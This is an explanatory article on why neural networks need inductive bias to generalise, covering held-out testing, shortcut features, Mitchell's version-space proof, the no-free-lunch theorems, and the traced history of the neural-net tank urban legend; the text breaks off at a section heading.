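# Background knowledge and generalisation in neural networks, with the story of the tank photographs

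## Learning from examples and the story of the tank photographs

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", using many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers collect examples of inputs with their correct outputs, called training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network reproduces those outputs. No programmer writes the rule that connects inputs to outputs. The aim is generalisation, which means giving correct answers on cases that were not in the training data.

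Generalisation needs explaining because any finite set of examples fits many rules, and those rules give different answers on new cases. Something other than the examples has to favour one rule over the rest. For more than thirty years, people have illustrated this problem with a story, probably untrue, about an army network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

### Training and testing a classifier

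A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It learns from labelled examples: photographs marked "tank" or "no tank", say, or, in an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook, e-mails that a user has marked as spam. A network starts with more or less arbitrary weights, so its first answers are arbitrary too, and training begins by measuring how wrong they are. One common measure, which appears in Li, Gai and Zhang's *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), is half the average squared gap between label and output:

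E = (1/2N) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the label of example i, written as +1 or −1, and f(xᵢ) is the network's output for that example.

Suppose a network with a single weight, w, must tell outdoor photographs (+1) from indoor ones (−1). Its output is w times x, where x is how far the picture's brightness lies above or below average. It trains on two photographs, an outdoor one with x = 0.5 and an indoor one with x = −0.5. If w starts at 0, both outputs are 0 and the error is 0.5. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts w in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 1, the first step moves w to 0.5, the outputs become 0.25 and −0.25, and the error drops to about 0.28. Further steps bring w towards 2, where both outputs match their labels exactly. Networks in practical use have millions or billions of weights, but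 they are trained by the same procedure. So are the language models inside chatbots, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, with the actual next piece serving as the label.

An error of zero shows only that the network reproduces its training examples. To find out whether it generalises, engineers set aside some of the labelled examples before training and check the trained network on those, which is called a held-out test. They usually split the collection at random, so both parts come from the same source and are sampled in the same way, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Researchers rank their methods by their results on held-out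 tests. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits once used to test new techniques, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

Testing on held-out examples is trustworthy within limits. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where entrants could repeatedly check their progress against one held-out set, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. They found that the repeated checking had inflated the scores very little. As the Max Planck Institute essay stresses, models that train on much of the web pose a separate problem, because nobody can be sure that the test questions were not already in the training data. Held-out examples also come from the same collection as the training examples, so they share whatever peculiarities the collection has.

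### Why perfect recall is not learning

The crudest way to get the training examples right is to store them. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, works through a lookup table for inputs that consist of three binary digits. The table has one row for each possible input and counts how often each label came with that input in training. The more frequent label becomes the answer. Where the counts are equal, a coin toss fixes the answer once and for all. Seven training examples give this:

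| Input | Times with label 0 | Times with label 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | coin toss |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | coin toss |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | coin toss |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | coin toss |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | coin toss |

The table gets five of the seven examples right, and no rule could do better, because two of the inputs occur with both labels. It contains no information about the four inputs that never appeared in training, so its answers for them are arbitrary.

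One could collect more examples to cover eight possible inputs, but there are far too many possible images for that to work. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and even if each pixel is only black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 237 digits. The 60,000 training images fill at most 60,000 rows. If the task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, the answer for almost any new image is decided by a coin flip.

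A lookup table needs only small changes to generalise to new images. Chatterjee replaced the giant table with a layered network of small ones, each with eight binary inputs picked at random from the layer before, and filled them all by the same kind of counting. This network was right on 89% of the training images and 87% of 10,000 held-out ones. With sixteen inputs per table, accuracy rose to 100% on the training images and fell to 66% on the held-out ones. Another method keeps every training image in memory and uses a measure of distance to find the stored image most like a new one, then copies its label. This method labelled 97% of the held-out images correctly.

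The methods used the same training images but differed in what they assumed could be inferred about one image from another. The giant table makes no such assumption, so an image that differs from a stored one by a single pixel is a separate row.

### The plot of the story

In the tank story, a network does much better than the lookup table but still goes wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, and his brother Stuart told it in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992). In their version, the army decides in the early days of the perceptron (a simple kind of neural network from around 1960) to train a network to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photograph a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks, and train a network to tell the two sets apart. It learns to do this, and also correctly sorts pictures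 from both sets that they had kept out of the training. To make sure, they take more photographs in the same wood, and the network fails completely on these. Someone eventually notices that the researchers had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty wood on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves call this a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web page that collects the many versions of the story, found no original source and concludes that it probably never happened. The story is therefore not evidence of how often networks fail this way. It still works as a thought experiment, because nothing in it is impossible.

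The network passes its held-out test. In another retelling, Fraser (1998), the scientists run this test because they worry that the network has "merely memorized which photos had tanks and which did not". They use photographs they had kept in a vault. A lookup table would have scored about 50% on these, but the network gets them all right, so it has generalised to new pictures from the same two days. The one-weight brightness network above would also have passed, without any information about shapes, because in both versions every tank in the held-out photographs stood in the same weather as the tanks in the training photographs.

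### Overfitting, shortcut features and distribution shift

Retellings often muddle what went wrong. In a 2001 version by Andrew Ilachinski, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes, the network drops to chance as soon as it receives images from outside the training set, without first succeeding on any of them. If those images came from the same collection as the training photographs, that would be a different fault, and detecting clouds would not explain it, because a network that detects clouds does well on any photographs in which clouds and tanks still go together.

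Overfitting means fitting accidents of the individual training examples, and it shows up as failure on a held-out test. Chatterjee produced a pure case by shuffling the labels of the MNIST images, which left nothing general to learn. The network of sixteen-input tables still got 98% of the training images right, but it got only 52% of the held-out images right, about what guessing would achieve.

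The tank network has a different fault. Its builders wanted it to respond to the presence of a tank, which makes that the intended feature. It responded to sunlight, which is a shortcut feature: a property that predicts the label in the collected data but not under the conditions that matter. Geirhos and colleagues separate the cases by the tests that each kind of rule passes, and their scheme carries over to the tanks like this:

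| What the network has learned | Training photographs | Held-out photographs | New photographs in other weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual training pictures (overfitting) | right | chance | chance |
| Sunshine means a tank (shortcut feature) | right | right | chance or worse |
| The look of a tank (intended feature) | right | right | right |

They also built a small example that anyone can run, in which a standard network learned to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the positions no longer matched the shapes. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels,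 since the moons were smaller. No number of held-out pictures with the same layout could show which rule the network had learned.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of the training data and those in which people use the model. It is a property of the data, not the network, and it can occur without a shortcut. If the army replaced its cameras, a network that had learned what tanks look like would also face a shift, but it might still work well. A shortcut can also go unnoticed for years if no shift exposes it. If the army had only ever photographed tanks in sunshine and empty woods under cloud, the weather detector would have kept its perfect score. Shift alone also doesn't explain why a network learns a shortcut. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) examines tasks in which the reliable feature alone would give the best possible predictions even on the training distribution,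 and finds that ordinary training still produces models that depend on the shortcut.

The new photographs also have to be of the right kind. Suppose they all come from one sunny day, and half of them show tanks. A weather detector answers "tank" every time and scores 50%, the same as a network that has learned nothing. If the researchers instead photograph tanks under cloud and empty woods in sunshine, the weather detector gets every picture wrong, and a score of zero is far more informative than 50%. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses this kind of swap to test models that control robots. During training, each spoken or written task appears with an irrelevant visual cue, and the test then swaps the pairings. The main measure is how often the robot attempts the task that belongs to the cue instead of the one in the instruction. This distinguishes following a shortcut from plain incompetence,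 a distinction missing from the usual telling of the tank story.

A link between sunshine and tanks comes purely from how someone collected the pictures, so more careful photography would have prevented it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes such sampling-induced correlations from ones that exist in the world. Waterbirds do appear in front of water more often than landbirds, so even a perfectly fair sample of bird photographs could lead a network to classify the background. If the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the water would be the intended feature and the plumage the shortcut, so the label "shortcut" always depends on the task. This may be part of why, as Li and colleagues complain, researchers still have no single formal definition. Some define a shortcut by its failure under distribution shift, others by its lack of a causal link to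 the label, and others by how easily tiny deliberate changes to the input disrupt it. The tank story fits the first definition most directly.

### Inductive bias and background knowledge

Both rules, sunshine and tanks, fitted every photograph the researchers had, so something other than the labels must have led the network to learn sunshine. Inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. It can come from the network's architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have learned the position shortcut with the stars and moons. Inductive bias can also come from chance differences in the starting weights. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that two networks with different starting weights may agree on all the training cases and differ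 completely on new ones.

Background knowledge, a narrower term, is information about the world or the task that does not come from the training examples and can serve as an inductive bias. Anyone who looks at the army's photographs knows that tanks also drive on cloudy days, but the network had only the photographs to learn from.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate the difference this makes with two animal experiments. Rats that fall ill after eating an unfamiliar food avoid it afterwards. But when an electric shock followed the food instead of nausea, the rats did not learn to avoid it, even after repeated trials. Nor did they learn to connect a sound with nausea. They behave as if they had built-in knowledge of what can cause sickness. In the other experiment, by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, hungry pigeons received food at regular intervals whatever they did, and each tended to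 repeat whatever it had happened to be doing when the food arrived. The pigeons could learn from any coincidence, and the tank network is in much the same position. Strong prior assumptions make it easier to learn from few examples, but they would also make a rat slow to learn that a certain food really does bring on shocks.

Some bias of this sort is unavoidable, a claim that the no-free-lunch theorem makes precise, but which bias a network should have is a separate question. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, everyone who builds networks agrees that a network should give the same output for further inputs of the same type, but what counts as the same type? One could hold that the tank network did generalise, but under a different definition of "type" from its makers'. This raises two questions: what a learner has to assume for learning from examples to work at all, and where that assumption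 should come from. It could come from a background that the network shares with human beings, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought, from the designer's knowledge of the task, or perhaps from nothing more specific than a preference for simple rules and a great deal of data.

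## Why examples alone do not settle new cases

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot justify the expectation, because the next loaf could be poisonous without contradiction. Past experience cannot justify it either, because relying on experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what needs to be justified. Hume concluded that people make such inferences out of habit.

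In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added that "the future will resemble the past" does not even pick out one prediction. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if observed before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If the green pattern continues, emeralds first examined after that date will be green, but if the grue pattern continues, they will be blue. The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to dismiss it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words you start with. Suppose "bleen" describes things that are blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" the artificial word.

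### Mitchell's proof

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell turned the puzzle into a short proof about learning programs in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Take a task with yes-or-no answers and a fixed stock of possible cases. A rule is then just a division of the cases into those that get a yes and those that get a no. The proof goes like this:

1. Start with every possible rule, so that the learner has no preference built in.
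2. Strike out each rule that gets a training example wrong. Mitchell called the set of survivors the version space.
3. Pick any case outside the training examples, and any surviving rule that answers yes to it. Change that single answer to no. The altered rule survives too, because it differs from the original only on a case that the examples do not cover.
4. The same change also works in the other direction, so the survivors come in pairs, one with a yes and one with a no. Exactly half of them answer yes.

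The rules that fit the examples are split evenly between the possible answers to every new case, however many examples the learner has seen. Like Chatterjee's lookup table, the learner could answer only for cases in its training data.

For example, suppose cases are described by five features, each with two possible values. There are then 2⁵ = 32 possible cases and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to divide them into yes and no. Now suppose the learner can use only rules that fix the values of some features and ignore the others, such as "large and red". For each feature, a rule can require either of the two values or ignore the feature, which gives 3⁵ = 243 rules. The learner can therefore express fewer than one in 17 million of the possible divisions.

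The restriction makes learning possible. Suppose each case is written as five digits, and the learner has seen that 11100 and 11111 are both labelled yes. With no restriction, 2³⁰ rules fit these examples, and half of them give no for 11101. Among the 243, any rule that covers both examples has to ignore the last two digits, because the examples differ there. Eight such rules remain, and all of them give yes for 11101 and 11110, which the learner has never seen.

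The drawback is that the correct rule may not be among the 243. If the real class contains only 11100 and 11111, all eight rules are wrong about 11101, and the two examples could not reveal the error.

Mitchell went on to list biases that a designer might reasonably build in, but the proof itself favours none of them.

Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, describe a learner that has to predict which blocks will stay put on a table. It has seen a small blue cube that stayed and a small red sphere that rolled off. If it uses only size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. If it uses only shape, it may conclude that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both conclusions fit both examples, but they give different predictions for a small blue sphere. People know that the sphere will roll because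 they have handled balls before, and the two examples don't supply that knowledge.

### Four rules that fit the tank photographs

The tank story has the same structure. Reduce each photograph to two facts, whether it shows a tank and whether the sun is out, and the army's collection looks like this:

| | Tank | No tank |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunny** | seen, with the answer "tank" | never seen |
| **Cloudy** | never seen | seen, with the answer "no tank" |

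Each of the two unseen cells could take either answer, so four rules fit everything the researchers had:

| Answer "tank" when the picture shows | Tank, sunny (seen) | No tank, cloudy (seen) | Tank, cloudy (new) | No tank, sunny (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tank | tank | no tank | tank | no tank |
| sunshine | tank | no tank | no tank | tank |
| a tank and sunshine | tank | no tank | no tank | no tank |
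| a tank or sunshine, or both | tank | no tank | tank | tank |

For each new kind of photograph, two of the four rules give the answer "tank" and two give "no tank", as Mitchell's proof requires. Taking more photographs of tanks in the sun and empty woods under cloud would not have eliminated any of the rules, because all four already classified both kinds correctly. The photographs held back for testing were of the same two kinds, so they could not eliminate any either.

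One photograph of a tank under cloud would have helped more than ten thousand more photographs like the originals, because it would have ruled out "sunshine" and "a tank and sunshine". A photograph of an empty wood in the sun would then have decided between the two remaining rules, "a tank" and "a tank or sunshine".

Careful collection cannot replace assumptions altogether. Filling all four cells settles the rule only because somebody has already decided that tanks and weather are the only things that matter. Suppose the army also owned two cameras. There would then be eight cells, and if the researchers photographed all four combinations of tank and weather with the old camera only, 2⁴ = 16 rules would still fit. Every further yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cells, and a photograph has thousands of pixels, so nobody will ever fill the whole table.

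### The no-free-lunch theorem

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the counting argument in general form. Suppose a task has n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen the correct answers for m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k answers, independently of the rest. The number of rules that fit the examples is therefore k multiplied by itself n − m times:

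kⁿ⁻ᵐ

Fixing the answer for one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the rules that fit the examples give that answer. This number is the same for every possible answer. In the tank table, n = 4, k = 2 and m = 2, so four rules fit, and two of them give each answer.

One worked example uses the numbers from 0 to 18, both as inputs and as answers. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and must work out what 0 goes to. There are 19¹⁶ rules that fit these examples, about 288 quintillion. Each of the nineteen possible answers for 0 has the same number of rules that give it, 19¹⁵, or about 15 quintillion.

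Nearly everyone would guess 0, from the rule f(x) = x. Here is another rule that fits:

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the two rules give the same outputs for all three examples. In arithmetic that wraps round at 19, as a clock does at 12, the longer rule gives 9 for the input 0.

Counting the rules in a family does not show which rule to prefer. A statistician might favour the straight line because bigger families invite overfitting. There are 19² = 361 rules of the form a₁x + a₀, but 19⁴ = 130,321 rules with terms up to x³, and with that many candidates some will fit three examples by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the longer rule also belongs to a family of 361, the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. This family looks contrived because they built it from the rule they wanted, but the feeling that straight lines are more natural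 is itself the bias that needs explaining. A preference for low powers of x can also fail. It does very badly on the rule that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would also call simple.

Standard statistical procedures do not settle new cases by themselves. A Bayesian statistician assigns each rule a probability and updates the probabilities as data arrive. If every rule starts with the same probability, each of the k possible answers to a new input still has probability 1/k after the m examples. One could instead draw rules at random from those that fit the training examples until one passes a test on held-out cases. With twenty held-out yes-or-no cases, about one random rule in a million gets them all right, and that rule still has only an even chance of being right on each remaining case. Passing a held-out test is good evidence when only a few candidate rules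 are tested, but something has to determine which few to test.

### Past experience as a source of bias

One might reply that nobody starts without background knowledge. People trust straight lines because straight lines have worked before, and an engineer who has trained many networks knows what tends to work.

Ebtekar and colleagues answer by repeating the count, this time treating each whole task as a single input and the complete correct rule for that task as its answer. If the learner knows the correct rules for all its past tasks and has r tasks still to come, (kⁿ)ʳ continuations fit its experience. These split evenly over all kⁿ rules that might be correct for the next task.

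Suppose the army had already trained ten networks to recognise other objects, such as lorries and ships, and the correct rule had always depended on the object and not the weather. A rule for tanks gives a yes-or-no answer in each of four cases, tank or no tank in sunny or cloudy weather, so there are sixteen possible rules. All sixteen are equally compatible with the ten earlier tasks, so counting the possibilities gives no reason to expect the weather to be irrelevant for tanks. Using the earlier tasks to favour one rule would assume that new tasks resemble old ones, which is the circular half of Hume's dilemma.

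They apply the same reasoning to natural selection, which might seem to have given animals their biases without any prior assumptions. In their toy model, each creature in an infinite population has a fixed rule that assigns a number from 0 to 18 to every number in that range. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that answer with that same number survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three. If the original population contained every rule equally often, this selection does not favour creatures that will be right about a new number, so when one comes on the fourth day, only one survivor in nineteen gets it right, the same rate as guessing.

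Real life did not begin with such a population. Simple mechanisms arise from chemistry more often than complicated ones, and Ebtekar and colleagues start from this to propose a general preference for rules that are easy to reach from what a learner already has. Experience is still useful under their argument. Ten earlier tasks are excellent evidence for a learner that already expects tasks to resemble one another, but they can't be the original source of that expectation.

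### Whether all learners are equally good

The best-known versions of the theorem are about averages. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners on cases outside the training data. He showed that, loosely speaking, for any two learners, each makes fewer errors than the other on equally many tasks.

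Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with breakfast. On each of three mornings, somebody guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible ways of guessing. Three of those ways produce the following numbers of wrong guesses (the last two guess "tasty" on the first day, when there is no yesterday to go by):

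| What happens | Always guess "tasty" | Guess the same as yesterday | Guess the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty, tasty, tasty | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| tasty, tasty, bad | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, bad, tasty | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| tasty, bad, bad | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| bad, tasty, tasty | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| bad, tasty, bad | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| bad, bad, tasty | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| bad, bad, bad | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every column has one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and the columns for the other 125 ways of guessing would too. Each way of guessing is therefore wrong half the time on average across the eight histories.

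Wolpert's most striking example involves cross-validation, a common method for choosing between learners. It trains each learner on part of the examples, tests it on the rest and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation does the same but keeps the one with the most errors. According to Wolpert, each method beats the other on equally many tasks.

Wolpert summed this up elsewhere by calling all learning algorithms equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote him emphatically denying that they are equivalent in practice. He was asking what one can prove about a learner without assuming anything about the task. The summary is still misleading, because the average itself contains an assumption.

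Schaffer's way of adding up performance gives every possible labelling of the cases the same weight. That is equivalent to a world in which a separate coin toss decides the label of each case, so the cases one has seen carry no information about the others. Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's law but held that his way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Chatterjee's digits with shuffled labels, which left his network guessing on held-out images, are an example of a task from such a universe. An average over all labellings consists almost entirely of tasks like that one. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, the uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. All learners do equally badly under that assumption, but Gordon and desJardins had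 already pointed out that one learner can still be better than another on a particular distribution of problems.

Wolpert granted that other weightings of the tasks are possible, but replied that as many of them favour A as favour B. He concluded that anyone who uses a particular learner must first show that the real weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this only moves the assumption up a level, since it now gives equal weight to all the weightings. They think Wolpert is the one who needs to provide a justification, and they doubt whether it makes sense to speak of a probability distribution from which learning tasks are drawn. Their argument is stronger, because not knowing how the world is arranged does not justify treating it as random.

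Every learner that works from data alone does badly on some task that another learner does well on. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of this in their textbook. If a learner sees examples of no more than half the possible cases, there is some task on which its expected error rate is at least a quarter, although another learner would get that task entirely right.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) collects results of this kind for learners that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. One result, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, starts with any prediction machine and builds a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the one the machine predicts. The machine is wrong every time, yet the sequence follows an exact rule, because anyone with a copy of the machine can work out the next digit. An engineer could therefore build another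 machine that predicts this sequence perfectly, along with every sequence the original could handle. The new machine is strictly better than the old one, so the two are not equivalent. But the same method produces a sequence that defeats the new machine, so there is no best one.

### Learners that take a model as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to how the theorems define a learner. In the theorems, a learner takes in only data and produces a rule. They call such a learner data-only. Many standard methods also need what they call a model, which is a set of candidate rules, each with a probability in Bayesian methods. The user chooses the model for the task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call these methods model-dependent. Such a method produces no answer without a model, so it makes little sense to ask whether the method on its own has the right bias.

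Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training examples. Suppose that new cases come from the same source as the examples, each drawn independently. Then the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best candidate in the model by at most

√(ln M / 2N)

where M is the number of candidates, N is the number of examples and ln is the natural logarithm. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 2.6 percentage points. Now reverse the method, so that it picks the candidate with the most errors. By the same mathematics, it ends up equally close to the worst candidate in the model. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. With 10,000 examples and a hundred learners to choose from, a simple version of it comes within about 2.1 percentage points of the best learner, and anti-cross-validation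 comes correspondingly close to the worst. To call the sensible methods and their reversals equally justified, Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude, is an aberration.

This guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem mainly because it only compares the chosen rule with the best candidate in the model, which may itself be poor. In a universe where coin tosses decide the right answers, every rule in a model of modest size is wrong about half the time, so the best and worst candidates hardly differ and a method does as well as its reversal. Once the model contains a good rule, the best candidate does better than the worst, and a method does better than its reversal. Wolpert also counted only errors on unseen cases, while learning theorists usually count errors on all cases, including those in the training data, but this makes little difference in practice because a new photograph is almost never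 identical to an old one.

The guarantee also weakens as the model includes more candidates. A model that contained every possible binary labelling of black-and-white MNIST images would have 2 to the power 2⁷⁸⁴ candidates, and no feasible number of examples would make the bound informative. The candidates that fit the examples would also split evenly over the label of any unseen image, which is the tie Mitchell described.

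In the tank example, the distinction shows where the choice between rules is made, but not which rule to choose. If the model includes both "a tank" and "sunshine" as rules, both fit all the photographs, so the method has to choose between them arbitrarily. The guarantee holds either way, because both rules are also right about further photographs from the same two days. It does not cover tanks under cloud, which come from a different source. If the model leaves out "sunshine", the method will choose "a tank" from the same photographs, but only because whoever wrote the model knew that the weather was irrelevant.

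Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect their view with a philosophical reply to Hume, which holds that each inference rests on its own assumptions rather than on a single shared assumption that nature is uniform. People can examine and dispute these assumptions one at a time, which is closer to how scientists and engineers argue. The reply does not remove Hume's problem, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit, because the choice of model also needs a justification, which will usually draw on earlier inferences with their own assumptions.

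### What the theorem leaves open

Wolpert, Sterkenburg and Grünwald, and Ebtekar and colleagues draw very different lessons from the theorem, but they all accept that a procedure whose only input is examples has to favour some rules over others, and that this preference cannot come from those examples. This also holds for a model-dependent method, where the preference comes from the model.

The theorem does not determine how specific the preference has to be. For the nineteen numbers, "try straight lines first" is enough, though it is hardly specific to those numbers. For the tanks, "ignore the weather" would be enough, and that is information about the task. The theorem also does not show how often learners go wrong in practice, because it counts every possible labelling, and nobody will ever encounter the vast majority of them.

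Neural networks do not fit easily into Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account, because a large enough network can approximate practically any rule, so the set of rules it can represent excludes very little. Ebtekar and colleagues call it misleading to explain the success of networks by this flexibility, as people often do, since the same kind of result holds even for histograms, and a learner that can fit anything can also fit the wrong continuation. If a network generalises, its architecture, its starting weights or the way training adjusts them must make it favour some rules over others, and in most cases no one has written that preference down. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that a clean separation of method and model is much more contentious in deep learning. A critic of the tank network would have no list of candidate rules from which to remove "sunshine".

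## Where the tank story came from and whether it happened

The tank story does not need to be true to work as a thought experiment, but many people tell it as history and use it as evidence of what neural networks do in practice. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI systems, lists it as Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". The report attached to that entry is the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which judges the story to be probably untrue.

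Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, wrote the essay after several people had searched for an original source for more than five years without finding one. It collects more than twenty versions of the story, and most of what anyone knows about the story's history comes from the essay.

### From the latest versions back to 1991

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, called the tank story a parable "which might or might not be fact". In Yudkowsky's version there are 200 photographs, half of them kept back for testing, and the Pentagon discovers the failure. Fraser's 1998 web page has the same details, and Fraser also warned that the story might be apocryphal. Linda Null and Julie Lobur repeated these details in a 2003 computer science textbook, but stated as fact that the US military had conducted the project.

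These details are similar enough to suggest that the later authors copied Fraser or somebody close to Fraser. The weather also suggests this. In the versions up to 1997 that mention it, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty wood under cloud. Fraser reverses this, and so do Null and Lobur, Yudkowsky and several others after 1998. At least one of these two groups must have the weather wrong, and apparently nobody in either had a report to check it against.

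In 1994 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira described a US defence contractor whose network had merely sorted pictures by their average brightness. He asked the readers of RISKS, an internet forum about computer failures, whether this had happened or was only "urban folklore". That year, Royston Goodacre and two colleagues used the story in a tutorial for chemists and credited it to the BBC television programme *Horizon*.

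Two texts from 1992 gave the story its best-known form. Dreyfus and Dreyfus introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", connectionism being the approach to AI that uses neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in nearly the same words in the book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. As Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the book drops the words "the legend of", which removes any hint of doubt. Neither text cites a source. The book revises one from 1972, which does not contain the story.

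The earliest version with a firm date is a similar story that the BBC broadcast on 8 November 1991, in the fourth episode of its documentary series *The Machine That Changed the World*. Branwen takes this as a sign that Hubert Dreyfus was already telling the story in 1990 or 1991. Earlier dates depend on memory. One reader of the essay recalled hearing about the tanks from a lecturer on a master's course in 1990. In 2017, Chris Brew recalled hearing the story in 1984, "with pigeons instead of neural nets".

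Other versions of the story differ in much more than the weather. Blay Whitby told it in a beginner's guide to AI in 2012, Gordon Rugg in an introduction to statistics in 2007, and a lecturer at Rice University in course notes in 2002. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told it on video in 2011. The table compares their versions with the ones above.

| Version | Setting | Photographs | Telltale feature | How the failure came to light |
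|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitby, 2012 | an army range with sand dunes | no number | angle of the shadows: tanks in the morning, empty range after lunch | the network answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |
| Minsky, 2011 | a US research institution, with a perceptron | no number | overall darkness, from a difference in developing two rolls of film | the researchers found out within hours |
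| Yudkowsky, 2008 | US Army | 200 | clouds over the tanks | the Pentagon ran its own tests |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO researchers, separating NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact tanks | no number | sunny Arizona against grey winter steppes | a demonstration for the military went wrong |
| Rice University, 2002 | Desert Storm (the 1991 Gulf War), with unmanned tanks | no number | flattering pictures of friendly tanks, blurry spy photographs of enemy ones | in trials, the tanks shot at everything or at nothing |
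| Fraser, 1998 | the Pentagon in the 1980s | 200 | clouds over the tanks | the Pentagon commissioned new photographs |
| Pereira, 1994 | a US defence contractor | no number | average brightness | the client supplied new images |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | the army in the early days of the perceptron | no number | sunshine and shadows with the tanks | the researchers took more pictures in the same wood |

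Careless retelling would garble even a real event, so contradictions like these do not prove the story false. The lack of a traceable original source is better evidence against it. Branwen compares another popular story, in which the founders of AI expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. That story is badly distorted, but anyone can trace it to a real document, the 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, which asked for ten people for two months and hoped for "a significant advance". Citations for the tank story lead back only to Dreyfus or another recent teller.

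Kaufman gave three further reasons for doubt. Even the earliest tellers called the story a legend, when the events could have been only five to ten years old. The story appeals to listeners because it lets them feel cleverer than the experts. And although many people would have worked on such a project, nobody had come forward to set the record straight. The first reason became much weaker in 2017, when a reader pointed out a 1964 paper about a machine that recognised tanks. Events from that time would have been about thirty years old, which is plenty of time for a legend to form. The third reason is not quite right, because two people who were active in the field in the early 1960s did describe what they remembered, and neither remembered a failed test.

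### Fredkin's question from the audience

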